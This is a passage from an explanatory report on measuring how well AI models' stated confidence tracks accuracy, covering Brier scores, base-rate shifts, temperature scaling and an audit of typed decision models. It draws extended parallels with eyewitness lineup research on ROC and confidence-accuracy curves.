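|---|---|---|---|---|
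| System A | 0.0056 | 0.0315 | 0.1875 | 0.1616 |
| System B | 0.0220 | 0.0240 | 0.1875 | 0.1855 |

Resolution is the part that reflects discrimination. It is high when the points of the CAC curve are far above and below the overall accuracy, and zero when the curve is flat. But it ignores whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a score that is 0 for every true claim and 1 for every false one. This score has the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0.

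Unlike ECE, the Brier score ranks the varying model from the beginning of this report above the constant one (0.074 versus 0.090, where lower is better). But it is still an unsafe way to rank models by how well they flag errors. A model that was right 95% of the time and always stated 95% would score 0.0475, better than either, although its confidence could not identify any of its errors. Reporting the score's three parts separately avoids this confusion.

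Some researchers use another version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over every option in a multiple-choice question. With two options, this doubles the score, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version.

### When fewer answers are correct

A CAC curve depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose System A faces harder questions and only 40% of its answers are correct instead of 75%, but its correct answers and its wrong answers are each spread over the four confidence levels as before. Of 3,000 answers, 1,200 are now correct and 1,800 are wrong. At 99% confidence there are 480 correct answers (40% of 1,200) and 144 wrong ones (8% of 1,800), so accuracy at that level falls from 93.8% to 76.9% (480/624).

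Bayes' rule gives the general result. In terms of odds,

odds that an answer is correct = overall odds × (share of correct answers at that level / share of wrong answers at that level).

The overall odds fall from 3 to 1 (75% correct) to 2 to 3 (40% correct), while the ratio in parentheses stays the same.

| Stated confidence | Ratio of the shares | Accuracy, 75% correct overall | Accuracy, 40% correct overall |
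|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.400 / 0.080 = 5.00 | 93.8% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 0.333 / 0.240 = 1.39 | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| 70% | 0.173 / 0.320 = 0.54 | 61.9% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 0.093 / 0.360 = 0.26 | 43.8% | 14.7% |

The ROC curve doesn't change, because the hit rate uses only correct answers and the false-alarm rate uses only wrong ones, so the AUROC is still 0.758. But ECE rises from 0.073 to 0.365. A user who had learned to trust System A's answers at 90% confidence would now find more than half of them wrong. The ratios in the table are the slopes of the ROC curve's four straight segments, so anyone who has the ROC curve and the base rate can work out the CAC curve.

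Mickes notes that lineup experiments usually include the culprit in half of the lineups, which fixes the base rate at 50%. The accuracies measured in these experiments apply to police work only if about half of real suspects are guilty.

If the new base rate is known, Bayes' rule can also correct the old accuracies. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives a formula that banks use to adjust estimates of which borrowers will default. With *a* as the old accuracy at some confidence level, *p* as the old base rate and *q* as the new one,

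new accuracy = (*q*/*p*)*a* / [(*q*/*p*)*a* + ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))(1 − *a*)].

The formula works only if nothing but the base rate has changed. AUROC would then stay the same, apart from chance, so a clear change in AUROC means that the formula doesn't apply. An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that the formula applies, because different ROC curves can have the same area under them. Jev's AUROC fell between the rheumatology exam and the patient descriptions, which suggests that more than the base rate had changed, although there were few patient descriptions.

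The kinds of questions people ask can change without changing the base rate much. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank where complaints rise from one in ten messages to four in ten after an outage. The share of messages that a model sorts correctly changes only if the model is better or worse at complaints than at other messages. The paper simulates such shifts on five datasets and concludes that, for the models tested, they mattered less than the calibration error already present.

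Confidence can also fall along with accuracy. In *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), Jev was less accurate on text in Indonesia's regional languages than on Indonesian, but its confidence fell by about as much and its ECE was no worse. The study also reports that Jev's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, based on a higher average error rate among accepted answers. That rate would go up anyway when a model makes more mistakes, so AUROC would be a better test.

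### Recalibration with a temperature

Replacing each confidence level with its accuracy is practical for System A, which has only four levels. When scores take many values, researchers more often use *temperature scaling*, which needs only one number, the temperature *T*. A model that chooses among options computes a raw score *z* for each one and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by *T* first:

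probability of option *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) / [exp(*z*₁/*T*) + exp(*z*₂/*T*) + …].

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 spreads them apart. Researchers choose the temperature that maximizes the average log probability of the correct options on a set of graded answers.

For a stated confidence *c*, "right" and "wrong" can serve as the two options, and the formula becomes

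new confidence = *c*^(1/*T*) / [*c*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *c*)^(1/*T*)].

The best temperature for System A is about 1.64. It changes 99%, 90%, 70% and 50% to 94.3%, 79.3%, 62.7% and 50%, and lowers the ECE from 0.073 to 0.018. Most of the remaining error comes from the answers at 50%, of which 43.8% are correct. No temperature can fix these, because equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. The ECE would probably be somewhat higher on new answers, since this calculation chooses and tests the temperature on the same answers. Nandakishore used separate answers for the two steps, and a temperature of 0.47 reduced Laya's ECE from 0.204 to 0.037.

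With two options per question, temperature scaling never changes how answers to different questions rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, it can change the ranking, and therefore the AUROC. Suppose a model gives the options in one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those in another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first answer has the higher confidence, 0.50 against 0.48. At a temperature of 0.5, the two confidences become 0.51 and 0.63. The second answer moves ahead because no other option in its question has a probability close to its own.

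This reordering seems to have little effect in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested three kinds of image-recognition model on pictures from 100 categories. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three but hardly improved their ability to decline pictures they would misclassify. Averaging five separately trained models helped more, because it changed which pictures had the highest confidence. Rabanser and Papernot advise against recalibrating by bins when the aim is to select answers, because it creates ties in confidence.

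Using one temperature for all questions can also make calibration worse. In the study by Khan and Misri, Laya needed opposite corrections for questions with many options and questions with few, and a single temperature raised its overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered the average ECE of the groups from 0.143 to 0.073. When they chose the temperatures without one of their seven question sets and then tested on that set, the average ECE was 0.099.

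Separate temperatures also change how answers from different groups rank against each other. With one cutoff for all questions and a target of 10% errors, Laya could answer 6.9% of the questions before the correction and 46.3% after it, with 10.5% of those answers wrong. But with a separate cutoff for each group, it could answer 45.4% using the original scores, so most of the benefit came from treating the groups separately.

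### An audit of typed decision models

Jev and Laya are *typed decision models*. Software can act on their probabilities automatically, for example by routing a message to a department whenever the top probability is above 0.95. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, October 2026) is an audit of how far such probabilities can be trusted. It tested Jev and five versions of Laya on Portuguese and English requests to a voice assistant. Each question offered the correct description of what the user wanted and four wrong ones. Brom used 1,000 requests in each language to fit temperatures and another 1,000 to measure the results, some of which are below.

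| Model | Language of the requests | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 94.7% | 0.020 | 0.905 |
| Jev | English | 96.2% | 0.019 | 0.894 |
| Laya typed-decisions | English | 90.1% | 0.232 | 0.884 |
| Laya typed-decisions, with further training | Portuguese | 95.5% | 0.021 | 0.958 |
| Laya English | Portuguese | 73.6% | 0.051 | 0.802 |

The AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. On English requests, the ECE of the typed-decisions version of Laya was twelve times Jev's, but their AUROCs were too close to tell apart. A temperature of 0.40 lowered Laya's ECE to 0.022. Jev can't be corrected this way because it rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. In about three quarters of its answers, one option has a probability of exactly 1.00 and the others have 0.00, and adjusting the temperature leaves these values unchanged.

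Again, a good overall ECE hid poor calibration on particular kinds of request. After scaling, the multilingual version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on all the Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. The smaller number of requests in that group explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Errors remained even at very high confidence. Among answers with a probability of 0.97 or more, Jev got 6 of 819 wrong in Portuguese and 5 of 862 wrong in English. The multilingual Laya, after further training on Portuguese requests, got 8 of 896 wrong.

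Jev's developer, TypeSafe, writes that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should happen 100% of the time, but adds that this applies to groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee any single answer. In Portuguese, 724 of Jev's 728 answers at 1.00 were correct, or 99.45% (exact 95% interval 98.60% to 99.85%), so the literal claim of 100% is false. But a displayed 1.00 can be rounded from any value of 0.995 or above, and the result is consistent with good calibration in that range.

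These 728 answers are still too few to establish that Jev is right at least 99% of the time at a confidence of 1.00, because the interval extends below 99%. The number needed depends on how many are wrong. If a model's true accuracy were 99%, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Brom uses a Bayesian version of this calculation that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand and requires a 95% probability that the true accuracy is above the target. Under this rule, 298 answers are enough if all are correct. The same rule gives the number needed when some are wrong.

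| Errors among the answers | Answers needed to support 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 298 |
| 1 | 472 |
| 2 | 627 |
| 3 | 772 |
| 4 | 912 |

To support a claim of 99% accuracy with four errors, Jev would have needed 912 answers at 1.00, which means testing about 1,250 Portuguese requests instead of 1,000. The English result, 776 correct out of 780, also falls short. Together the two results give 1,500 correct out of 1,508, just enough to support 99%, but the two sets match item by item, so they are not independent evidence. With no errors, a claim of 95% accuracy would need 58 answers, and 99.5% would need 597.

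The sample sizes include only answers at the confidence level being tested. System A gives 99% confidence to 32% of its answers, so collecting 298 answers at that level would take about 930 questions. Its 20 errors in 320 such answers already rule out 99% accuracy. The results also apply only to questions like those in the test. When Brom replaced the wrong options with ones closer to the correct answer, Jev's accuracy on the same requests fell by 4.2 points in Portuguese and 3.9 in English.

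## What eyewitness researchers disputed: which measure answers whose question

For decades, eyewitness researchers compared lineup procedures by their *diagnosticity ratio*, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of lineups containing the culprit in which the witness picks the culprit. The false-alarm rate is the share of lineups without the culprit in which the witness picks the innocent suspect. In 2012 two researchers proposed replacing the ratio with ROC curves. The dispute that followed matters for language models because much of it was about who would use the result and for what decision.

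### A ratio that changes with the threshold

The ratio helps someone judge how strongly an identification points to guilt. If half of all suspects are guilty and the ratio is 5, then by Bayes' rule a suspect the witness picks is five times as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the probability of guilt is 83%.

The ratio is a poor way to compare procedures, though, because it changes with the threshold. The invented model System A has a different ratio at each of its four thresholds.

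| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Every row uses the same answers and confidence scores. Someone who saw only the ratios 5.0 and 1.4, reported from two separate tests, would probably conclude that the first system was much better.

This weakness affected a long-running comparison between two kinds of lineup. In a *simultaneous* lineup, the witness sees all the photographs at once. In a *sequential* lineup, the witness sees them one at a time, and in most experiments the procedure ends at the first "yes". Wixted and Mickes trace the case for sequential lineups to a 1985 experiment by Lindsay and Wells, in which the innocent suspect closely resembled the culprit. In simultaneous lineups, witnesses picked the guilty suspect 57% of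 the time and the innocent suspect 42% of the time, a ratio of 1.36. In sequential lineups, the rates were 50% and 17%, a ratio of 2.94. Many later studies also found a higher ratio for sequential lineups, and by 2013 about 30% of US police agencies had adopted them or made them an option.

But sequential lineups reduced correct identifications as well as false ones. Witnesses may simply have become more reluctant to pick anyone, which would raise the ratio just as a higher threshold does for System A. Clark drew attention to this trade-off in 2012, and Wixted and Mickes responded with *The Field of Eyewitness Memory Should Abandon Probative Value*, which recommends the ROC curves that radiologists already used to compare diagnostic methods.

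They later illustrated the problem with two invented procedures. With the first, witnesses pick 80% of guilty suspects and 5% of innocent ones, a ratio of 16. With the second, they pick 60% and 2%, a ratio of 30. The first procedure could still be better despite its lower ratio. If telling witnesses to be more careful lowered its rates to 65% and 2%, it would catch more culprits than the second without endangering more innocent people. An ROC curve can reveal this because it shows the rates at many thresholds, while a single pair of rates covers only one.

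Some studies found a larger area under the ROC curve for simultaneous lineups than for sequential ones, while others found no clear difference. In 2014 a National Research Council committee called ROC analysis "a positive and promising step". The International Association of Chiefs of Police dropped its recommendation of sequential lineups in 2016, and a US Department of Justice memo allowed either kind in January 2017.

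### Three responses in two categories

Wells, Smalarz and Smith objected that lineups don't fit the ROC method. A witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup, but an ROC curve needs two categories. Researchers usually count only picks of the suspect as positive and combine the other two responses. *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information* (2015) argues that this discards evidence, because a witness who picks a filler or rejects the lineup gives the police some reason to think their suspect is innocent.

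Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, reply that the diagnosticity ratio combines the same two responses. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to keep the ratio, but it doesn't recover the lost evidence.

The amount lost can be estimated from figures in *Use and Misuse of Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in Eyewitness Identification* (Yang and Moody, 2021). The paper reanalyzes an experiment in which the culprit had a distinctive facial feature. In one condition, the researchers covered that area of every face so that the suspect wouldn't stand out. Witnesses then picked a filler in 34.6% of the lineups that contained the culprit and 44.2% of those that did not. If half of all suspects are guilty, a filler pick lowers the probability of guilt from 50% to about 44%, and a rejection lowers it by the same amount. This is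 weak evidence of innocence, but it could matter in a case with little other evidence.

Some models keep the three responses separate. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023) uses one that estimates how often witnesses detect the culprit's presence, detect the culprit's absence, pick a suspect who stands out, or guess. This model requires more assumptions than an ROC curve, but it can show that a lineup is unfair.

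The critics also objected that lineup curves are incomplete. In a fair lineup of six, even witnesses who always pick someone will choose the innocent suspect only one time in six, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed about 0.167. Researchers therefore compare partial areas under the curves, up to a false-alarm rate that both procedures reach. Wixted and Mickes accept that the ranking could change beyond that point if the curves crossed.

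*Distinguishing Between Investigator Discriminability and Eyewitness Discriminability* describes how to complete the curve by adding points for filler picks and rejections. In Yang and Moody's example with the covered feature, counting every pick of a suspect gives a false-alarm rate of 0.088. Counting filler picks as well raises it to 0.530. Police would reach that point only if they treated a suspect as guilty after the witness picked someone else, so the added part of the curve has little direct practical use.

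### Fillers that draw off errors

In a *showup*, the witness sees only the suspect, so every mistaken identification is of that person. In a lineup, many mistaken identifications are of fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. The critics call this *filler siphoning*. They argue that it makes lineups appear to improve witnesses' ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, when lineups only spread witnesses' errors across more people.

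Wixted and Mickes, in *ROC Analysis Measures Objective Discriminability for any Eyewitness Identification Procedure*, replied with data their critics had also used. Witnesses picked 61% of guilty suspects and 42% of innocent ones in showups, compared with 67% and 10% in lineups. They therefore classified both groups more accurately in lineups, whatever the reason and whatever share of suspects is guilty.

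Siphoning alone would not produce these figures, because fillers also draw witnesses away from guilty suspects. Wixted and Mickes calculated what would happen if memory and caution were the same in both procedures. Witnesses would pick 57% of guilty suspects and 16% of innocent ones in showups, and 44% and 11% in lineups. Both rates are lower in lineups, and the two ROC curves lie almost on top of each other. To match the real data, Wixted and Mickes had to set their model's sensitivity index, *d′*, to 0.70 for showups and 1.63 for lineups.

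A comparison between lineups can reverse depending on which picks count as false alarms. Wixted and Mickes put the issue as a question, "Discriminability between what and what?" In the same experiment, fair lineups had a larger area than lineups with implausible fillers when only picks of innocent suspects counted as false alarms, but a smaller area when the critics counted filler picks too. Rotello and Chen point out that the second calculation measures how well witnesses separate the culprit from everyone in a culprit-absent lineup. Implausible fillers make that easy, but they don't protect an innocent suspect.

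Lampinen's objection came from simulations in which showups and lineups produced different curves even though the witnesses' memories were equally good. Rotello and Chen repeated the simulations with many more thresholds. The curves were almost identical up to a false-alarm rate of about 0.10, and the partial areas typically differed only in the fourth decimal place. The curves separated at lower confidence, where fillers are more likely to draw witnesses away from the guilty suspect. Lampinen had used relatively low thresholds, which made the difference seem more important than it was.

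Why lineups work better is less settled. For *Why are lineups better than showups*, Colloff and Wixted tested over 3,600 people with showups, lineups and a hybrid of the two. They favor the explanation that seeing several similar faces helps witnesses notice which features matter. *Fair Lineups Improve Outside Observers' Discriminability, Not Eyewitnesses' Discriminability* defends siphoning as the reason fair lineups work better than biased ones. Police can choose lineups without knowing why they work better, but the reason matters to psychologists who study memory.

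### The witness and the investigator

Yang and Moody argue that lineup ROC curves measure how well an investigator can judge whether the suspect is guilty, not how well a witness can tell faces apart. The witness has to decide whether the culprit is among six faces, without knowing which face is the suspect's. The investigator knows which one is the suspect's and uses the witness's response and confidence to judge that person's guilt.

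Wixted and Mickes have come to a similar position in different words. They distinguish *empirical discriminability*, or how well a procedure sorts guilty from innocent suspects, from the overlap between memory signals in the witness's mind. They say the partial area measures only empirical discriminability and that they never claimed otherwise, though *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information* had presented this as a concession. Neither side now treats the area as a pure measure of memory.

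Rotello and Chen gave simulated witnesses the same memory signals in simultaneous and sequential lineups. When the sequential procedure stopped at the first face above the threshold, its hit rate rose as the threshold fell, but then began to drop, because a witness with a very low threshold accepts the first photograph, which shows the culprit only one time in six. When witnesses could continue and replace an early choice with a stronger one, the curve matched the one for simultaneous lineups. A difference in the area under the curve can therefore come from the stopping rule, even when memory is the same.

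Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) propose a model of the witness's own task in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*. Most earlier models place every face on one scale of memory strength, but theirs uses one scale for the suspect's signal and another for the strongest filler's. If filler signals average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the strongest of five averages 1.16, so a guilty suspect with a weak signal will often rank below a filler. Suppose the witness picks the face with the strongest signal if that signal exceeds a criterion, and otherwise picks nobody. The two scales then form a plane with three regions, one each for picking the suspect, picking a filler and picking nobody.

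Under these assumptions, the rejection rates are enough to estimate *d′*. A witness rejects a culprit-absent lineup only if all six signals fall below the criterion. If this happens in 50% of such lineups, each signal falls below the criterion with probability 0.50^(1/6) = 0.891, which puts the criterion at 1.23. A culprit-present lineup replaces one of the six signals with the culprit's, so if witnesses reject 30% of these lineups, the culprit's signal falls below the criterion with probability 0.891 × 0.30/0.50 = 0.53. The culprit's average signal is then about 1.14, which is *d′*.

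The calculated *d′* depends on the rule a witness uses to pick a face. A witness might pick a face only if it matches their memory clearly better than the next best face does, and the same rejection rates would then give a different *d′*.

Yang and colleagues have a more basic objection to drawing the curve from confidence, which is that witnesses might pick a face because its signal is strong but base their confidence on how far it stands out from the others. Keeping only the highly confident identifications would then give different results from telling witnesses to be more careful. Researchers have drawn lineup curves both ways, and Wixted and Mickes describe the results as similar but not identical. Yang and colleagues cite the mismatch as evidence that witnesses use different rules for picking a face and for judging their confidence. An investigator can still use a curve drawn from confidence,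 because confidence is what the witness reports.

### Area and the cost of errors

Yang and Moody object to using the area under the ROC curve to rank procedures, even for investigators. The area averages over false-alarm rates that may never occur in practice, and it can hide that two curves cross. They recommend calculating the expected benefit of the threshold investigators actually use.

In their example, wrongly classifying an innocent suspect as guilty matters ten times as much as correctly classifying a guilty one, and there are five guilty suspects for every innocent one. Each point on the curve then gets a score of

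hit rate − (10/5) × false-alarm rate.

The fairer lineups, in which the suspect's feature is covered, score highest when investigators accept every pick of the suspect, at 0.287 − 2 × 0.088 = 0.111. The unfair lineups, in which the feature stands out, score at most 0, even if investigators accept only highly confident picks. But if investigators also treated filler picks as signs of guilt, the fairer lineups would score lower than the unfair ones, at −0.427 compared with −0.393.

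Lampinen had also argued that choosing the procedure with the larger partial area can be irrational. *ROC Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2017) replies that Lampinen restricts which points one may compare, and that the most useful point will generally lie on the higher curve. The reply is right when one curve is higher throughout the range, but if the curves cross, someone has to estimate how harmful each kind of error is before choosing a procedure.

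### Choosing a procedure or weighing one identification

Mickes recommends ROC curves to policymakers choosing between procedures, and confidence-accuracy characteristic (CAC) curves to judges and jurors weighing an identification that has already happened. This builds on a distinction Wells introduced in 1978 between *system variables* and *estimator variables*. The legal system can control system variables, such as the type of lineup, but it can't control estimator variables in a particular case, such as how long the witness saw the culprit.

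A policymaker needs more than the CAC curve because two procedures can produce equally reliable identifications but not equally many. Mickes imagines 1,000 witnesses and two kinds of lineup. Confident identifications are 90% accurate in both, but one lineup yields 300 of them and the other 150, so the first is more useful to the police. Jurors who hear about one confident identification don't need to know how many others the procedure would have produced.

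Mickes uses an experiment by Palmer and colleagues to show how the two analyses can differ. Participants saw a research assistant for either 5 or 90 seconds and later tried to identify that assistant from a lineup. Over the same range of false-alarm rates, the partial area was 0.098 after 5 seconds and 0.128 after 90, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Participants who had the 5-second view made highly confident identifications less often, but those identifications were about as accurate as the highly confident ones made after 90 seconds.

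An expert who tells jurors that a brief view makes an identification unreliable may therefore mislead them if the witness was highly confident from the start. Mickes suggests explaining that memory is worse after a brief view, but that witnesses usually lower their confidence to match. This experiment's evidence for equal accuracy comes from comparing points and their standard errors on a graph, so it doesn't rule out a modest difference.

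Witnesses don't always make this adjustment. In another experiment, Mickes showed 500 students four faces for three seconds each and later tested them on one face with either a showup or a lineup of six. The showup had a smaller partial area than the lineup, 0.037 compared with 0.065, and its confident identifications were also less accurate. If half of all suspects were guilty, the published counts imply that identifications made with 100% confidence would be right about 84% of the time in showups and 98% in lineups, so a juror would need to know which procedure the police had used.

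The type of lineup is thus a system variable for the police but, in effect, an estimator variable for the juror, who can't change it. Not every policy choice depends on discrimination, either. Instructions that encourage witnesses to pick someone may only move the threshold along the same curve. If so, the best instruction depends on how harmful each kind of error is and what share of suspects are guilty.

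### Choosing a model or trusting one answer

Applying this division to language models relies on an analogy, and some parts of it are stronger than others. A company can choose its model, prompt and method of computing confidence, much as a police force can choose how to run its lineups. Someone reading a finished answer can't change how the model produced it and needs to know how often answers with that level of confidence are right.

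The argument for measuring what a reader needs to know applies well to language models. Freyer and colleagues tested several decision models on medical questions. Two of them, Clef and Mercury Decide, had the same AUROC, but Mercury Decide's high-probability answers were wrong more than twice as often as Clef's. A doctor with one such answer could not use the AUROC to judge how likely it was to be wrong.

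For the company, choosing between two confidence scores for the same answers is the closest match to choosing between lineups. The choice of score doesn't change which answers are right, just as the choice of lineup doesn't change whether a suspect is guilty. Kim and Kang made this kind of comparison when they recomputed token probabilities without changing the answers or grades. If one score has a higher ROC curve throughout, the company can use it to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

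Changing the model, or a prompt that affects the answers, breaks this match because it also changes how many answers are right. Suppose another model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and has the same hit and false-alarm rates as System A. At 99% confidence, it gives 360 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, compared with System A's 300 and 20. The ROC curves are identical, but the second model is clearly better. A lineup researcher can ignore the base rate when ranking procedures because the procedure doesn't affect it, but someone comparing models can't ignore it.

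The warning about crossing curves does apply here. System B's curve crosses System A's and has a smaller area under it. Suppose a company gains one point for each correct answer it accepts and loses some number of points for each wrong one.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Best result with System A | Best result with System B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 180, accepting 99% only | 270, accepting 99% only |
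| 1.5 points | 440, accepting 70% and above | 375, accepting everything |

System B is the better choice when errors do serious harm, even though the area under its curve is smaller. Mickes advises policymakers to choose the procedure with the higher curve and then, if necessary, make witnesses more cautious. Making System A more cautious would not help here, because it has no confidence level above 99% and its curve is lower in the range that matters.

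### What has no counterpart in a language model

Open-ended answers have no fillers. If a model names the wrong television station, nobody has marked that station in advance as a harmless mistake, and the user may believe it. Each answer is also graded as either right or wrong, so the objection about forcing three responses into two mostly doesn't apply.

Fillers in a police lineup protect innocent suspects because police know the fillers are innocent and can disregard mistaken picks of them. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question offer no such protection. A person using a model to choose among possible diagnoses doesn't know which ones are wrong, so any wrong choice could cause harm. When lineup researchers haven't designated an innocent suspect, they often estimate the false-alarm rate by dividing the filler picks by the number of people in the lineup. Applying that correction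 to a six-option test would understate the false-alarm rate by a factor of six.

A model's ROC curve also doesn't have to stop early, because researchers can lower the confidence threshold until every scored answer passes. Refusals are the nearest thing to rejected lineups. Lineup researchers still count rejected lineups in the total when they calculate hit and false-alarm rates, but researchers who test models often leave refusals out.

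The distinction between witness and investigator partly applies to language models. A user can act only on the score that the model or its developer provides, so the ROC curve for that score is the relevant one for the user. But it doesn't measure all the information inside the model. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token probabilities after the original prompt had a higher average AUROC than stated confidence did for the same answers. So even if one score has a low AUROC, another might separate right from wrong answers better.

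Yang and colleagues' concern about witnesses could apply to models too. A model may produce its answer in one way and its stated confidence in another. If so, telling the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure could leave a different set of answers from letting it answer everything and then discarding those below 90%. A developer who plans to use such an instruction should test it directly, because a curve drawn from confidence scores may not predict the instruction's effect.

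## Whether high confidence can be trusted when conditions are poor

Witnesses who saw a culprit from far away, or only briefly, do worse on lineups. Some of them are still certain, and a court needs to know whether they are right as often as equally certain witnesses who had a good view. Similarly, people who ask a language model unusually hard questions need to know whether the answers it gives at 99% confidence are right as often as they are on ordinary questions.

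In 2017 Wixted and Wells argued that highly confident eyewitness identifications are "remarkably accurate" if police run the test properly and it is the witness's first. They call such a test *pristine*. The lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, the officer running it doesn't know which person is the suspect, the instructions warn that the culprit may be absent, and the officer records the witness's confidence at once. In a pristine test, bad lighting or a long distance during the crime should not make a highly confident witness much less reliable.

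Wixted and Wells insist on using confidence from the first test because confidence can grow afterward for reasons unrelated to memory. Before Ronald Cotton's trial for rape in 1985, the victim, Jennifer Thompson, hesitated over a photo lineup for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy". She became more confident after police encouraged her, and identified Cotton with certainty in court. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells argue that the legal system erred by relying on her confidence at the trial and ignoring her doubt at the lineup.

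They treat a witness's low confidence on a first test as a warning however police ran the test, but they treat high confidence as good evidence only if police ran it well.

### Demanding more evidence when memory is weak

Witnesses who had a poor view could still be accurate when confident if they needed a stronger memory signal before feeling confident. In 2018 Semmler and colleagues proposed that witnesses do this by basing their confidence on a *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of a memory signal of a given strength if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent.

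Suppose the signals for guilty and innocent suspects form bell curves with the same spread, and *x* is the strength of a signal in standard deviations above the innocent average. Then

likelihood ratio = exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2),

where *d′* is the distance between the two averages. If a witness looking at a single suspect claims high confidence only when the ratio is at least 20, the signal has to reach

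*x* = ln(20)/*d′* + *d′*/2.

The table compares this witness with one who always requires a signal of 2.5, when half of all suspects are guilty.

| *d′* | Signal required for a ratio of 20 | Guilty suspects identified with high confidence | Accuracy | Guilty suspects identified if the signal stays at 2.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 31% | 98% | 31% | 98% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.6% | 96% | 7% | 91% |
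| 0.5 | 6.2 | almost none | 96% | 2% | 79% |

As memory gets worse, the first witness makes very few confident identifications, but they stay accurate. The second witness also makes fewer, and a larger share of them are wrong. Fewer confident identifications are therefore not enough to show that witnesses have raised their standards, because the number would fall even if they hadn't.

The theory also predicts that a low-confidence identification will require less signal as memory weakens. A ratio of 1 requires a signal of *d′*/2, which falls from 1 to 0.25 as *d′* falls from 2 to 0.5. The thresholds for low and high confidence should therefore spread apart.

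Witnesses can adjust this way only if they know how poor their memory is. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, doubt that witnesses always know this. They cite an experiment in which answering easy or difficult questions before a lineup changed what witnesses believed about their memory but not how well they recognized the culprit. They also object that the theory doesn't specify how weak memory must be before confident witnesses become unreliable.

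### Witnesses at a distance

In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) tested the claim with data that Ayala, Smith and Wells collected from 6,230 people. The participants saw a culprit at a simulated distance of 10, 60, 110, 160 or 210 feet and then tried to pick the culprit from a lineup. Wixted and Mickes counted a rating of 90 or more out of 100 as high confidence. The culprit-absent lineups had no designated suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted a sixth of the filler picks from these lineups as picks of an innocent suspect.

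Highly confident identifications of suspects were about 97% accurate overall. At 10 feet, about a third of the participants made such identifications, more than 400 in total. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, and 89% of their 33 identifications were accurate. The fitted thresholds also spread apart with distance, as the theory predicts. The thresholds and the accuracy are better evidence for the theory than the drop in the number of confident identifications, because that number would also have dropped if witnesses had kept a fixed standard.

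An experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues with 3,762 participants had a less reassuring result. Wixted and Mickes estimated the following figures from its published tables and graphs. At 3 meters, participants made about 121 high-confidence identifications of suspects, and about 97% were accurate. At 20 meters, where *d′* was only 0.29, they made just 19, and 63% were accurate.

Wixted and Mickes warn against drawing strong conclusions from only 19 identifications, because a few careless participants could have a large effect. They add that real witnesses can decline to view a lineup if they didn't get a good look. But the 19 consist of about 12 identifications of guilty suspects and an estimated 7 of innocent ones, and the estimate of 7 comes from dividing roughly 42 confident filler picks by six. A rough 95% interval for the accuracy is 47% to 76%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to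 explain the result, although careless answers from a few percent of the participants might.

Twenty meters is about 66 feet, and confident witnesses in the other experiment were still very accurate at 60 feet. A court can't tell from the distance alone whether a view was too poor for confidence to be reliable.

### Children who stayed confident

Moore and colleagues tested 485 children aged 5 to 8, 357 aged 9 to 13, and 213 adults. They all watched two men steal a woman's shopping bags through virtual-reality headsets, with the thieves' faces visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Everyone then saw one lineup with a culprit and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "very unsure" to "very sure", with an emoji for each point.

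Memory was poor in every group, with *d′* between 0.14 and 0.66, and the longer view made no clear difference. When children were "very sure", their identifications of suspects were only about 56% accurate (about 52% for the younger children and 70% for the older ones, although the older group's result depends on only six correct identifications).

No adult identified a culprit while "very sure", so the researchers couldn't plot the adults' accuracy at that level. In lineups without the culprit, adults chose "very sure" for 4% of their decisions, compared with 10% for older children and 34% for younger ones. Likelihood-ratio theory predicts such caution when memories are as weak as the adults' were. The younger children had even weaker memories but didn't lower their confidence to match.

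If the claim is meant to cover young children, the experiment is a clear exception to it. The experiment is weaker evidence about adults, because they made almost no confident identifications. The headset image may also have been less sharp than normal vision, which would help explain why people remembered poorly even after a 34-second view.

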